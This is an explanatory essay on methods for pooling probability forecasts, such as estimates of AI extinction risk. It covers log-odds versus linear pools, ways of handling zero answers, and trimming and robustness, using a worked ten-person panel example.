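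Log-odds measure evidence only relative to a starting point. The first expert has moved much further than the second if both started at 50%. But if both started at the fair-coin figure, the first hasn't moved at all, and the second has multiplied their odds by more than 100,000.

People who estimate AI extinction risk start from different defaults. A sceptic may reason that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, say one in a million, and wait for evidence to raise that number. Someone else may think that creating beings smarter than ourselves is dangerous by default, say 10%, and wait for evidence to lower it. The sceptic's number may then reflect a choice of default and little evidence. It could still be right, but there is no reason to count it as a stronger signal than the 10%.

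Even if everybody does share a starting point, averaging the log-odds is usually not the right way to combine evidence. Suppose again that two people start at 10%, but this time each finds a separate fact that is a hundred times as likely if extinction isn't coming. Both now say 0.11%. Someone who knew both facts would say 1 in 90,000, but every kind of average gives 0.11%. Tammet and colleagues give the correct formula for such cases, where the two pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is fixed. If the shared starting probability is π, then

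combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × (1 − π)/π

The last factor removes the starting odds once, because both answers contain them. If survey answers were really like this, the log-odds pool would give low answers too little influence, so an argument from independent evidence can't justify the amount it gives them.

Tammet and colleagues identify situations in which the log-odds pool of two answers is exactly right. In one, both people rely on the same evidence, so their answers agree and any average gives the same result. Another involves whole distributions and averaged samples. In a third, both people exaggerate. Suppose they start from even odds and each has independent evidence that justifies odds of 1 to 9. Together, the two pieces of evidence justify odds of 1 to 81. If each person doubles their log-odds and reports 1 to 81, the log-odds pool is also 1 to 81.

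By the same arithmetic, ten people would each have to multiply their log-odds by ten, so someone whose evidence justified odds of 1 to 2 would have to answer 1 to 1,024. It would be a strange coincidence if respondents exaggerated by a factor exactly equal to the number of respondents. Tammet and colleagues don't prove that these are the only situations in which the log-odds pool is exact, but nobody has described one that resembles a survey on AI extinction.

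A rule can be useful without being exact. In their simulations, Tammet and colleagues measured how much using the wrong rule increased the log score, in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats).

| Where the two answers come from | Linear pool | Log-odds pool | Multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of two readings of the question applies, and nobody knows which | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
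| Independent evidence, with doubled log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

The log-odds pool is best in one situation here, second best in the others, and never far behind the linear pool. But the answers in the simulation with independent evidence never fell below 5%, and the losses change when one answer is tiny. If one person says 10%, another says one in a billion, and each is equally likely to be right, the correct probability is 5%. The log-odds pool gives about 1 in 95,000, for a loss of 0.54 bits, which is 270 times the 0.002 in the table. The opposite mistake, saying 5% when the correct probability is 1 in 95,000, gives a loss of only 0.07 bits.

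### A bet that one expert can overturn

The same problem is easier to see in a decision. Suppose you can choose between $10 for certain and a gamble that pays $500,000 if some event happens. Two experts put the chance of the event at 10% and 0.1%. The log-odds pool is 1.04%, so the gamble is worth about $5,200 on average, and you take it. Then the second expert lowers their estimate to one in a billion. The log-odds pool drops to 1 in 95,000, the gamble is now worth only $5.27, and you take the $10. If the second expert's estimate falls to zero, the pool does too, and you take the $10 however large the prize is.

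Many people find this absurd. One expert still says 10%, and if there is even a modest chance that this expert is right, the gamble is worth thousands of dollars. With a linear pool, it is worth about $25,000, however small the second expert's estimate is. A government considering a precaution against AI extinction is in a similar position, because the precaution's value is proportional to the probability of the disaster.

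Supporters of the log-odds pool can question the story on the grounds that two competent experts would hardly ever disagree by a factor of a hundred million unless one had decisive information, as when one of two people betting on a coin toss has already seen the result. If the second expert is well calibrated and would stake their own money at a billion to one, you should probably listen to them and refuse the gamble.

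This works if the expert has already allowed for the risk, described by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, that the argument behind an estimate is flawed. But specialists often report a tiny probability straight from a model. For such an expert, a change from 0.1% to one in a billion may only reflect a new version of the model.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* also argues that decisions depend on probabilities. Whether one expert says 1% or 3% can change what you should do, but it seldom matters whether another says 0.01% or one in a billion.

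The choice between the two pools is closely linked to the choice of scoring rule. Suppose two experts say 10% and 0.1%, and you would otherwise repeat the answer of one picked at random. Under the log score, the log-odds pool of 1.04% improves on that by 0.043 nats whether or not the event happens, and no other answer guarantees as much. Under the Brier score, the linear pool of 5.05% gives the largest guaranteed improvement, 0.00245. Someone who cares about the difference between 0.1% and one in a million therefore has a reason to average log-odds, unless both numbers would lead them to the same action.

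Much of the dispute depends on why the respondents disagree. If each has different evidence, low answers should get a lot of weight, perhaps more than a geometric mean of odds gives them. If they have seen the same evidence but hold competing models of the world, one of which is right, the linear pool, which averages their probabilities, is correct.

For AI extinction, the second description seems more accurate. If the gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters had come mainly from facts only one side knew, months of debate should have narrowed it much more than they did. Some knowledge is hard to put into words, such as an engineer's sense of how AI systems fail, so the XPT doesn't rule out a difference in knowledge. But it gives little reason to think that someone who answers one in a million knows something the others haven't heard.

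That is a reason to limit the influence of very small answers, but not to ignore the difference between 5% and 0.5%. People can describe what would make them choose one of those figures over the other. Hardly anyone can describe what would make them choose one in a billion over one in a million, yet in the panel of ten that choice halves the pooled probability.

### Leaving out the zeros

Some respondents who answered exactly 0% weren't taking the question seriously, but others were only rounding. Leaving out everyone who answered 0%, a common response to the problem of zeros, would therefore discard some serious answers.

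Leaving out an answer of zero can also make the pool higher than if that person had given a small positive probability. In the panel, the log-odds pool of the first nine answers is 4.31%. If the tenth person says one in a million, the pool is 1.52%, and at one in a billion it is 0.77%. If they say zero and the researcher drops the answer, the pool is 4.31%, higher than if they had said 1%. Dropping the answer is equivalent to assuming that the tenth person agrees with the pooled estimate of the other nine, which is almost certainly false of someone who chose zero.

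Discarding zeros doesn't help with tiny positive answers either. Somebody who knows about the policy and wants to influence the result can type 0.0000001% instead. Researchers who want to keep these respondents in the pool need a way to limit their influence, such as a floor on the estimates.

### The record on real forecasts

The log-odds pool has a good record in practice. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared pooling rules on forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The log-odds pool had a better Brier score than the linear pool or the median.

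The best results came from an "extremized" version, which multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor greater than one. The idea is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and stays too close to 50%, so the group should be more confident than its average member. In these data the best factor was between 1.16 and 3.92.

Extremizing would greatly reduce the panel's estimate of AI extinction. With x at 1%, a factor of 1.5 turns 3.73% into 0.76%, and a factor of 2.5 turns it into 0.03%. Each answer would also move the result more, because extremizing multiplies the exponent in F^(1/n) by the same factor. Extremizing assumes that respondents who know too little lean towards 50%, which isn't true of a person who knows nothing about AI and answers 0%.

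Forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, support the same conclusion. The next table gives the scores on 847 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, with more weight on recent forecasts. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |

The choice of rule mattered less than the weights on the forecasts. Without the extra weight on recent forecasts, the log-odds pool had a Brier score of 0.130, worse than any rule in the table.

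Extremizing did less well here. A factor of 2.5 worsened the log score of the log-odds pool to about 0.386. A factor of 1.5 gave the best scores on recent questions, but the person who tried it already knew the outcomes, and one can nearly always find a factor that would have improved past scores. As a group, the forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a factor that suited the older questions would have been too strong for the newer ones.

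Part of the log-odds pool's lead may also come from the kind of questions asked. Many ask whether some striking event will happen, and Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chances, which favors rules that give lower numbers. The geometric mean of the probabilities themselves always gives a slightly lower number than the log-odds pool when forecasters disagree, and it scored slightly better, at 0.114 and 0.368. The log-odds pool would partly correct people's estimates of AI extinction risk if they are also too high, but would make the error worse if they are too low.

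None of this evidence includes answers as small as those in the dispute. The Metaculus comparison sorted all forecasts into 99 values from 1% to 99%, so it contained no values below 1%. Half the questions had at least 78 forecasters. With 78, one person moving from 50% to 1% would have cut the pooled odds by only about 6%. In 1978, David Seaver had eleven groups of four people answer general-knowledge questions. He found little difference between the linear and log-odds pools, but the individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules nearly agree.

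Even if some forecasters had answered one in ten thousand, 69 geopolitical questions would have been far too few to test such answers. If the events were that rare, almost certainly none would have happened, so a rule that let the smallest answers pull the pooled estimate towards zero would have looked excellent.

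## Floors, clipping and replacing zeros

Anyone averaging log-odds must first decide how to treat an answer of exactly 0%. Averaging log-odds is the yes-or-no case of the logarithmic pool, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines only for forecasts that give every outcome a probability above zero. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, a study of combined forecasts by language models, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) let a single forecast of 0 make the combined forecast 0, but use 0.5 when forecasts of both 0 and 1 occur. Survey researchers usually replace the zero with a small positive number, and their choice of number can affect the average more than most of the answers do.

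### Refusing, clipping or replacing

A questionnaire can exclude zeros from the start. Metaculus tells forecasters to enter a number between 0.1% and 99.9%. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, these limits keep its "Baseline" score, a version of the log score, between −897 and +99.9 on a yes-or-no question. But someone who puts the risk at one in a million must then enter a figure a thousand times too high or not give a forecast. Anyone who later reads the data can't tell this person from someone who believes the risk is 0.1%.

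After people have answered, the analyst can clip their answers by picking a floor, such as 1%, and raising every lower answer to it. Analysts who use a 1% floor usually also lower answers above 99% to 99%. With that floor, answers of 0%, one in a million and 0.1% all become 1%, so the differences between them don't affect the result. Clipping doesn't erase the original answers, so someone else can repeat the calculation with a different floor.

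Zero replacement changes only answers of exactly zero, as if each respondent had rounded down a particular positive probability. If the analyst replaces zeros with 0.1%, an answer of 0.0000001% still counts as one in a billion, so it has far more influence on the pool than an answer of 0, even though 0 is lower.

### The panel with a zero in it

Suppose the tenth person on the panel of ten answers zero. Replacing the zero with 1% gives a pooled probability of 3.73%, the same as if that person had answered 1%. Clipping all answers to a minimum of 1% also raises the ninth person's answer from 0.1% to 1%, which adds 2.31 to the sum of the log-odds and raises the pooled probability to 4.66%.

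| Value or floor | Only the zero replaced | Everyone clipped |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.99% | 5.69% |
| 1% | 3.73% | 4.66% |
| 0.5% | 3.49% | 4.07% |
| 0.1% | 2.98% | 2.98% |
| 0.01% | 2.38% | 2.38% |
| 1 in a million | 1.52% | 1.52% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.77% | 0.77% |

The columns agree at 0.1% and below because no positive answer on the panel is lower than that. A floor built into the question would give the same figures as clipping if everyone with an estimate below the floor entered the lowest number allowed. But a respondent who wanted to enter 0% might skip the question, or might take the lowest number allowed as a hint about what a normal answer looks like and enter something higher.

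Of the replacements for zero in the table, a tiny value such as one in a billion moves a log-odds pool the most, because it makes that answer by far the most extreme on the panel. The same value would be harmless in a linear pool, since it hardly differs from the zero the person wrote.

The value that replaces a zero matters more when more people answer zero. If one person in ten answers zero, lowering the replacement from 1% to one in a million divides the pooled odds by about 2.5. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, a quarter of the researchers gave 0% to the worst outcome, and the same change would divide their pooled odds by ten.

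No floor suits every question. For AI extinction by 2030, the superforecasters in the XPT had a median of 0.0001%, so clipping at 0.1% would raise at least half of their forecasts, most of them a thousandfold or more. Floors also add up across questions. If a survey asked about each year from 2027 to 2100 separately and raised every answer below 0.1% to 0.1%, the implied risk by 2100 could not be lower than 7.1%, even if every respondent thought extinction practically impossible. The evidence that people can't distinguish one in ten thousand from one in a million is a reason to clip, but it doesn't determine where to set the floor.

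### A fixed 1% for political forecasts

Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, faced this problem with forecasts from more than 2,300 people on 166 international political events. Every question received at least one forecast of 0 and one of 1, often from people who can't have been completely sure. The researchers changed 0 to 0.01 and 1 to 0.99. Forecasters gave probabilities to two decimal places, so 0.01 was the smallest positive answer they could give, and replacing zeros had the same effect as clipping at 1%.

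Ariely et al. suggested replacing 0 and 1 with 0.02 and 0.98. Allard, Comunian and Renard kept only probabilities within a range such as 0.001 to 0.999 and discarded the rest. Satopää and colleagues, who cite both, preferred not to discard data.

They report that their results hardly depended on the exact choice, as long as it was reasonable and kept extreme forecasts from becoming highly influential in log-odds. But the choices they had in mind were close together. Moving an answer from 1% to 2% changes its log-odds by 0.70, compared with 9.2 for moving it from 1% to one in a million. Their condition also assumes that very low answers should not be highly influential, which is the point in dispute for AI extinction.

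### The percentile rule in aggutils

The Forecasting Research Institute's free R package, aggutils, includes a function for calculating the geometric mean of odds. By default, it replaces each zero with the 5th percentile of the non-zero forecasts and then averages the log-odds (Hickman and Jacobs, 2023, *Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts*, the package's manual). Users can choose a different percentile.

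The nine positive answers on the panel, sorted by size, have eight steps between them. Under R's default method, the 5th percentile lies 5% of the way along those steps, or 0.4 of a step from the bottom. The lowest two answers are 0.1% and 1%, so the zero becomes

0.1% + 0.4 × (1% − 0.1%) = 0.46%

and the pooled probability is 3.46%.

Replacing zeros with the 5th percentile of the positive answers, rather than a fixed number, means that nobody has to choose a floor by hand. The replacement also adapts to the question, so a zero for extinction by 2030 will normally become a smaller probability than a zero for extinction by 2100. In a large survey with few zeros, the 5th percentile reasonably represents one of the lowest answers.

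On a small panel, the rule can count a zero as higher than another person's nonzero answer. Here the zero counts as 0.46%, more than four times a colleague's answer of 0.1%. Answering zero instead of 0.1% therefore raises the pooled estimate from 2.98% to 3.46%. The replacement value also depends on who else took part. Without the colleague who answered 0.1%, the same zero would count as 1.35%.

The problem gets worse when several people answer zero. Suppose one of the two people at 5% and the people at 2%, 1% and 0.1% change their answers to zero. Five positive answers remain, and their 5th percentile is 6%, so the four new zeros and the existing one all count as 6%. By lowering their estimates, these four people raise the pool from 3.46% to 8.84%.

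The function in the package's source code, *R/agg.R*, replaces each zero with 10^−12 percent, a probability of 1 in 100 trillion, if everybody answers zero. If nine people answer zero and one says 5%, it replaces each zero with the 5th percentile of the positive answers, which is 5%, so the pool is also 5%.

The code also replaces answers of 100% with the 95th percentile of the other answers. If the panel's most worried member moved from 30% to 100%, the code would count the new answer as 16%, which is below the next-highest answer of 20%. It doesn't change tiny positive answers, so an answer of one in a billion would still pull the panel's combined estimate down to 0.77%.

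The package can also extremize the pooled estimate, using a factor that depends on the number of respondents. For ten respondents the factor is 1.62, which turns the panel's 3.46% into 0.45%. Extremizing also makes the result more sensitive to the value that replaces the zero. Lowering that value from 1% to one in a million reduces the extremized result from 0.51% to 0.11%, a 4.5-fold drop, compared with a 2.5-fold drop without extremizing.

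All of this describes version 1.0.2, from August 2023. The institute's repository also lists *aggutils* 2.0.0, with the same set of functions, so anyone using the package should state the version and check how it handles zeros.

### Economists and the logarithm of zero

Economists have the same problem with earnings. They often measure effects on the logarithm of earnings, because a change in the logarithm is roughly a percentage change, but people without a job earn nothing and zero has no logarithm. A common fix is to add 1 before taking the logarithm. Another is to use the inverse hyperbolic sine, or arcsinh, which behaves almost like a logarithm for large values but is defined at zero.

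Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, show that results obtained this way can depend on the units. Suppose a training course takes one person from no earnings to $100 a week and another from $100 to $200. In dollars, adding 1 and taking logarithms gives gains of 4.62 and 0.69. Switching to cents doubles the first person's gain to 9.21 but leaves the second's at 0.69. Chen and Roth prove that whenever a treatment changes the share of people at zero, the choice of units can make the average effect any size.

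They checked how much this matters by replicating ten papers from the *American Economic Review* that had used arcsinh and multiplying each outcome by 100. In five of the ten, the estimated effect changed by more than 100% of its original size. In the three where it changed by less than 10%, the treatment had almost no effect on the share of zeros.

Multiplying the outcome by a large factor a changes the estimated treatment effect by about ln a times the treatment's effect on the share of people with outcomes above zero. In a study by Carranza et al., the treatment raised that share by 5.5 percentage points. With ln a = 4.61, the predicted increase is 0.055 × 4.61 = 0.25, which matches the estimate's rise from 0.20 to 0.45.

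Chen and Roth point out that changing a variable's units is equivalent to changing the constant added before taking the logarithm. Probabilities have no units to change, but a replacement value for zeros works in much the same way as that constant. Suppose the panel hears a lecture about AI risk, and only the tenth person changes their estimate, from 0% to 1%. The pooled estimate after the lecture is 3.73%, but the measured effect of the lecture depends on how the analyst handled the earlier zero.

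| Value for the zero | Pool before | Pool after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.73% | 3.73% | None |
| 0.1% | 2.98% | 3.73% | 25% |
| 1 in a million | 1.52% | 3.73% | 146% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.77% | 3.73% | 387% |

A researcher could use the same ten pairs of answers to report either that the lecture had no effect or that it almost quintupled the group's estimate. Comparisons between years or groups of respondents have the same weakness if the share of zeros differs.

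Adding a constant to every answer has the advantage of preserving their order. If the analyst adds 0.1 percentage points to all ten answers, the zero becomes 0.1%, the 0.1% becomes 0.2%, and the pooled estimate is 3.26%. Metaculus similarly adds a small uniform density to every forecast on questions about quantities and dates, to prevent extreme scores. But the constant is as arbitrary as a floor, and here it doubles the answer of someone who may have meant exactly 0.1%.

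Chen and Roth prove that, for treatment effects, no formula can get rid of the arbitrariness. When outcomes can be zero, no measure is at once an average of individual effects, independent of the units, and possible to calculate without knowing what each person would have done under the other treatment. The theorem isn't about surveys of opinion, but the alternatives they suggest carry over quite well. One is to express the effect on the average as a percentage, which for a survey means using a linear pool. Another is to state how much a move away from zero is worth, as an analyst does by choosing a floor and defending it. A third is to report the zeros and the other answers separately, which for the panel would be "one in ten answered zero, and the pool of the other nine is 4.31%".

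### Measurements below the detection limit

Chemists who test soil or water for pollutants often get the result "not detected", which means that the concentration was too low for the instrument to measure. They have most often recorded such results as a fraction of the detection limit, such as half. For respondents who round to whole percentages, the equivalent limit is 0.5%, because they round anything lower to zero. Replacing the panel's zero with half that limit, 0.25%, would give a pooled estimate of 3.26%.

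Helsel (2006), in *Fabricating data*, describes this substitution as making up data. By his account, two decades of research had shown that it gives poor estimates and often obscures patterns and trends. It can hide a real difference between two sites or create a false one. He thinks scientists should generally consider it unacceptable, particularly because better methods exist.

The warning applies more strongly to a log-odds pool. In an ordinary average of concentrations, a sample below the detection limit lies between zero and that limit, so substituting half the limit can't be wrong by more than half the limit. On a logarithmic scale, the error can be arbitrarily large. A chemist can also retest a pollution sample with a more sensitive instrument, but a respondent may have no more precise belief to measure.

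A sample reported as "not detected" may still have a concentration above the detection limit. *Nondetects, detection limits and the probability of detection* uses data on five soil pollutants from a 1988 study of Love Canal, a contaminated site in New York State. For some pollutants, a sample with a concentration exactly at the limit had almost a 100% chance of detection, but for others the chance was only about 50%. A zero in a survey is ambiguous in the same way, because a person who rounds to the nearest 5% will write 0% for a belief of 2%.

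Survey researchers could test the remedies on a group of forecasters who gave fine-grained answers. They would round the answers to whole percentages, apply each remedy to the zeros this creates, and see which one brings the pooled estimate closest to the pool of the original answers. George, Gains-Germain and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on cook stove emissions in *Censoring trace-level environmental data*. They hid the measurements of one pollutant below chosen thresholds and examined how far different methods then misjudged its average and spread. Because the survey test would create zeros only by rounding, its result wouldn't apply to zeros from respondents who reject the question.

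### Zeros as censored answers

Statisticians call a value censored when they know only that it lies below (or above) some limit. An analyst who treats zeros this way assumes a shape for the distribution of beliefs and finds the version that best fits all the answers, counting a zero only as evidence that a belief lies below the limit. The analyst doesn't have to choose a number for the zeros.

Suppose that people's log-odds follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The limit for somebody who rounds to whole percentages is

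c = ln(0.005/0.995) = −5.29

A positive answer with log-odds z contributes the height of the bell curve at z. A zero contributes the probability of lying anywhere below c. With m zeros, the likelihood of the whole set of answers is

L(μ, σ) = Φ((c − μ)/σ)^m × product over the positive answers of (1/σ) φ((z − μ)/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. A computer finds the μ and σ that maximize L, and converting μ back into a probability gives the pooled estimate.

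The best fit for the panel is μ = −3.42 and σ = 1.93, which gives a pooled probability of 3.16%. Replacing the zero with 0.18% would give the same result. The 0.18% comes from the spread of the other nine answers, which suggests how far below the limit a panel member's belief is likely to be.

The censored model also handles several zeros. When four more panel members switched to zero, the aggutils rule raised the pooled estimate from 3.46% to 8.84%. The censored model lowered it from 3.16% to 0.82%, because half of the group was then below the limit and the fitted curve moved down.

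The limit can differ between respondents, depending on the form they used or how they rounded their other answers. If the tenth person seems to round to the nearest 5%, the limit is 2.5% and the pool is 3.6%. If they seem to round to the nearest tenth of a percent, the limit is 0.05% and the pool is 2.5%. The limit affects the result about as much as a floor does, but researchers can look for evidence of how a person rounds, and there is no comparable evidence for a floor of one in a million. Positive answers can have ranges too, so that an answer of 1%, for example, contributes the probability of a belief between 0.5% and 1.5%.

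The model is least reliable below the limit, where beliefs are not observed. It assumes a normal distribution, which is symmetrical, so the mean equals the median and the model infers how low the sceptics' estimates go from how high the most worried respondents' estimates go. Real beliefs need not be symmetrical. If the beliefs of people who answer zero instead averaged 5 below the limit in log-odds, at about 1 in 30,000, the panel's pooled estimate would be 2.1%.

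Published figures can do little to test the assumption, as the survey of AI researchers that Kauk analysed shows. A normal curve with that survey's median of 5% and 95th percentile of 70% would have its 5th percentile at 0.12%, which most people would round to the 0% that Kauk found. The published figures therefore fit the model, but they would be the same if the lowest 5% of researchers had believed the probability was one in a billion. Chen and Roth make a similar criticism of the long-established economic models that handle zeros by assuming the shape of a distribution, saying that the assumptions are often hard to justify.

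A normal curve also gives everybody a probability above zero, so it leaves out people who really mean zero. They can be added as a separate group. If w is that group's share of the population, each zero contributes w + (1 − w)Φ((c − μ)/σ) to the likelihood, and each positive answer's contribution is multiplied by 1 − w. But the data don't show which group a zero comes from, so the estimate of w depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Follow-up questions would give better evidence. If w is above zero, the geometric mean of odds for the whole population is still zero, so the model can give a pooled estimate only for people who think extinction is possible.

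### Reporting the zeros

Since every method needs an assumption that the answers can't check, a survey report should let readers try their own. It should state how many people answered exactly 0% and exactly 100%, the smallest positive answer, and the smallest answer that the form accepted. If the form had a floor, the report should also say how many people chose it. It should say whether the analyst replaced zeros or clipped all low answers, and give the pool at several floors. For the panel, a few sentences are enough:

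One of the ten respondents answered 0%, and the smallest positive answer was 0.1%. The geometric mean of odds is 3.7% if the zero is replaced with 1%, 3.0% with 0.1%, 2.4% with 0.01%, and 1.5% with one in a million. Without that respondent, it is 4.3%.

If a summary has room for only one figure, the researchers should choose the floor before they see the answers. Otherwise they can pick, perhaps without meaning to, the floor that gives the result they expected.

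The list of results also shows whether the zero matters for a given decision. A government that would pay for a precaution if the risk were above 1% can do so under any of the five figures. If its threshold were 3%, the decision would depend on what the tenth person meant by zero, so it would be worth asking them.

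## Trimming, winsorizing, the median and weights

An analyst who picks a floor must decide what number a zero stands for. Rank-based rules avoid that decision by sorting the answers and limiting the influence of the lowest and highest, whatever their values. Trimming discards a fixed share of the answers at each end and averages the rest. Winsorizing keeps every respondent but replaces the answers at each end with the nearest answer that trimming would keep. The median uses only the middle answer, or the middle two.

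Suppose the sorted log-odds run from z₁, the lowest, to zₙ, and the rule acts on k answers at each end. The trimmed pool averages

L = (zₖ₊₁ + … + zₙ₋ₖ) / (n − 2k)

The winsorized version, adapted from the formula that Weiss and Roetzer, in *comb WA*, give for a software function, is

L = (k zₖ₊₁ + zₖ₊₁ + … + zₙ₋ₖ + k zₙ₋ₖ) / n

### How many bad answers a rule can bear

The breakdown point of a rule is the largest share of answers that someone could replace with any values without being able to move the result arbitrarily far. On the log-odds scale, moving it arbitrarily far includes moving it to minus infinity, a probability of zero. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of lecture notes, gives the ordinary mean a breakdown point of 0, because one bad value can move it any distance. The log-odds pool is an ordinary mean of log-odds, so its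 breakdown point is also 0.

The notes also prove that the j-th smallest of n values has a breakdown point of min(j − 1, n − j)/n. After trimming k answers at each end, the smallest answer left is the (k + 1)-th smallest, which stays within the range of the good answers as long as no more than k answers are bad. A trimmed or winsorized pool therefore has a breakdown point of k/n. The median of ten answers depends on the fifth and sixth, each of which has a breakdown point of 4/10. The median's breakdown point approaches one half as the group grows.

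Some statisticians, including Davies and Gather (2007) in *The Breakdown Point*, instead define the breakdown point as the smallest share of bad answers that causes a breakdown, which is one answer more than the largest share that doesn't. By this definition, the median of ten answers has a breakdown point of 5/10 and the log-odds pool has one of 1/10.

A high breakdown point alone doesn't justify choosing a rule, because it doesn't measure how far the result can move before it breaks down. The linear pool reaches zero only if everyone answers zero, but changing one answer from 0% to 100% would raise the panel's linear pool from 8.31% to 18.31%.

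### The panel with one zero and with two

Suppose the tenth member of the panel answers zero. The sorted answers are then 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Dropping the lowest and the highest leaves eight answers whose log-odds add up to −27.06. Their average is −3.38, which gives a probability of 3.28%. The last column of the table shows the result if the person who said 0.1% also switches to zero.

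| Rule | Breakdown point | One zero | Two zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds pool | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop one at each end | 10% | 3.28% | 0 |
| Winsorize one at each end | 10% | 2.83% | 0 |
| Drop two at each end | 20% | 4.20% | 4.20% |
| Winsorize two at each end | 20% | 3.79% | 3.79% |
| Median | 40% | 5% | 5% |

Winsorizing one answer at each end gives a lower result than dropping one because winsorizing counts the second-lowest answer, 0.1%, twice. It also counts the second-highest, 20%, twice, but 0.1% is much further from the middle in log-odds. The double counting also makes winsorizing more sensitive to the second-lowest answer. If that answer were one in a million instead of 0.1%, dropping one at each end would give 1.41% and winsorizing one would give 0.73%.

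Rank-based rules that trim or winsorize a fixed number of answers have an advantage over the 5th-percentile replacement in aggutils, because nobody can raise the pooled estimate by lowering their own.

### How much trimming real surveys would need

A symmetrical trim keeps zeros out of the average only if the share it discards at each end is at least as large as the share of respondents who answered zero.

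| Survey | Share of zeros | Total share to discard |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023, direct question | At least 5% | At least 10% |
| US public, June 2023 | 13% | 26% |
| AI researchers, 2022, five outcomes | 25% | 50% |

The first row assumes that the survey's published 5th percentile of 0% is an exact zero. By default, the trimming function in aggutils drops a tenth of the answers at each end, which would leave zeros in both of the other surveys. A common form of winsorizing raises every answer below the 5th percentile to that percentile, which would fail in all three surveys because the 5th percentile is zero.

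Small panels also vary by chance. If a quarter of a large population would answer zero, a random panel of ten has a 76% chance of containing at least two zeros and a 47% chance of containing at least three. Dropping one answer at each end would therefore give a pooled estimate of zero about three times in four, and dropping two nearly half the time. The median becomes zero only if at least six of the ten answer zero, which has a 2% chance. (With five zeros, the middle two answers are zero and a positive number. Their ordinary average is positive, but averaging their log-odds gives zero.)

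As with a floor, the analyst should decide how much to trim before seeing the answers. Trimming three answers at each end instead of two changes the panel's result from 4.20% to 4.77%.

### Why trimming tends to raise the estimate

Trimming the same number of answers at each end is neutral only if the low answers are about as far from the middle as the high ones. In log-odds, the panel's highest answer, 30%, is 2.1 above the median, while an answer of one in a million is 10.9 below it. Dropping both removes much more downward pull than upward pull.

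The next table uses the panel whose tenth answer is one in a million. It applies the same trimming to the linear pool, where the long tail is at the high end instead of the low end.

| Dropped at each end | Log-odds pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.52% | 8.31% |
| One | 3.28% | 6.64% |
| Two | 4.20% | 5.50% |
| Three | 4.77% | 5.50% |
| Four (the median) | 5% | 5% |

Trimming moves both pools towards the median, which more than triples the log-odds pool and cuts the other by 40%. People who trim a log-odds pool to protect it from careless sceptics should expect a higher estimate of the risk, and should report that trimming raised it.

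Another argument for the median is that it avoids a bias in the ordinary average. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Two reasons to make aggregated probability forecasts more extreme* that probabilities near 0% have much more room to err upwards than downwards, so random errors push the ordinary average towards 50%. The average of log-odds arguably avoids this bias too. But none of the three methods corrects for the caution of forecasters who know only part of the evidence. Extremizing is meant to correct for that.

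### When the lone low forecaster is right

Suppose ten astronomers estimate the chance that a newly found asteroid will hit the Earth. Nine have seen only the first night's observations and say 2%. The tenth has also seen this morning's tracking data, which almost rule out a collision, and says 1 in 100,000. Since the tenth knows everything the others know, the right answer is 1 in 100,000.

The log-odds pool is 0.94% and the linear pool is 1.8%. Dropping one answer at each end, winsorizing one at each end, and taking the median all give exactly 2%, the same result as if nobody had collected any new data. The log-odds pool is the closest to the correct value, but it is still more than 900 times too high.

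Now suppose that the tenth astronomer has no new data and misplaced a decimal point. The ten numbers are the same, but the right answer is 2%. The trimmed pool is correct this time, and the log-odds pool is less than half the right answer. No rule based only on the ten numbers can give the right answer in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an analyst has to ask the tenth astronomer for a reason or find out how reliable that person's other answers have been.

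If several people hold independent pieces of evidence, the evidence combined may justify a probability lower than any of their individual answers. Satopää notes in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* that trimmed means and medians, like ordinary averages, always stay between the smallest and largest predictions, so none of them can produce that lower figure.

Trimming makes more sense when somebody is trying to manipulate the result. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) analyses groups in which some experts report honestly and others try to do damage. It finds that a truncated mean, which leaves out the extremes, is the best rule when the loss is the absolute error. The result concerns experts who recommend decisions. Even the optimal rule was vulnerable to adversaries when the range of possible reports was wider, and a survey that accepts any probability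 gives adversaries a very wide range.

### Trimming in tests on real forecasts

Jose and Winkler (2008), in *Simple robust averages of forecasts*, found that trimmed and winsorized means were slightly more accurate than the ordinary mean and less likely to be badly wrong. They suggest trimming 10% to 30% of the forecasts or winsorizing 15% to 45%, with higher percentages when forecasters disagree more. The two methods differed little. If the percentages count both ends together, as the wording suggests, the heaviest trimming removes 15% at each end, which would leave some zeros in a survey where a quarter of the answers are zero.

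*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl, 2014) supports trimming for a different reason. The more forecasters disagree, the more underconfident a linear pool tends to be, and discarding the lowest and highest forecasts makes it more confident. If the forecasters are overconfident and much alike, it is better to discard the moderate forecasts instead. The paper found that trimmed pools can beat the linear pool on probability forecasts from the US and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters, which cover economic quantities such as growth and inflation. On the AI panel, discarding the highest and lowest answers also makes the linear pool more confident, by lowering it, but it makes the log-odds pool less confident, so this evidence doesn't directly apply to the log-odds pool.

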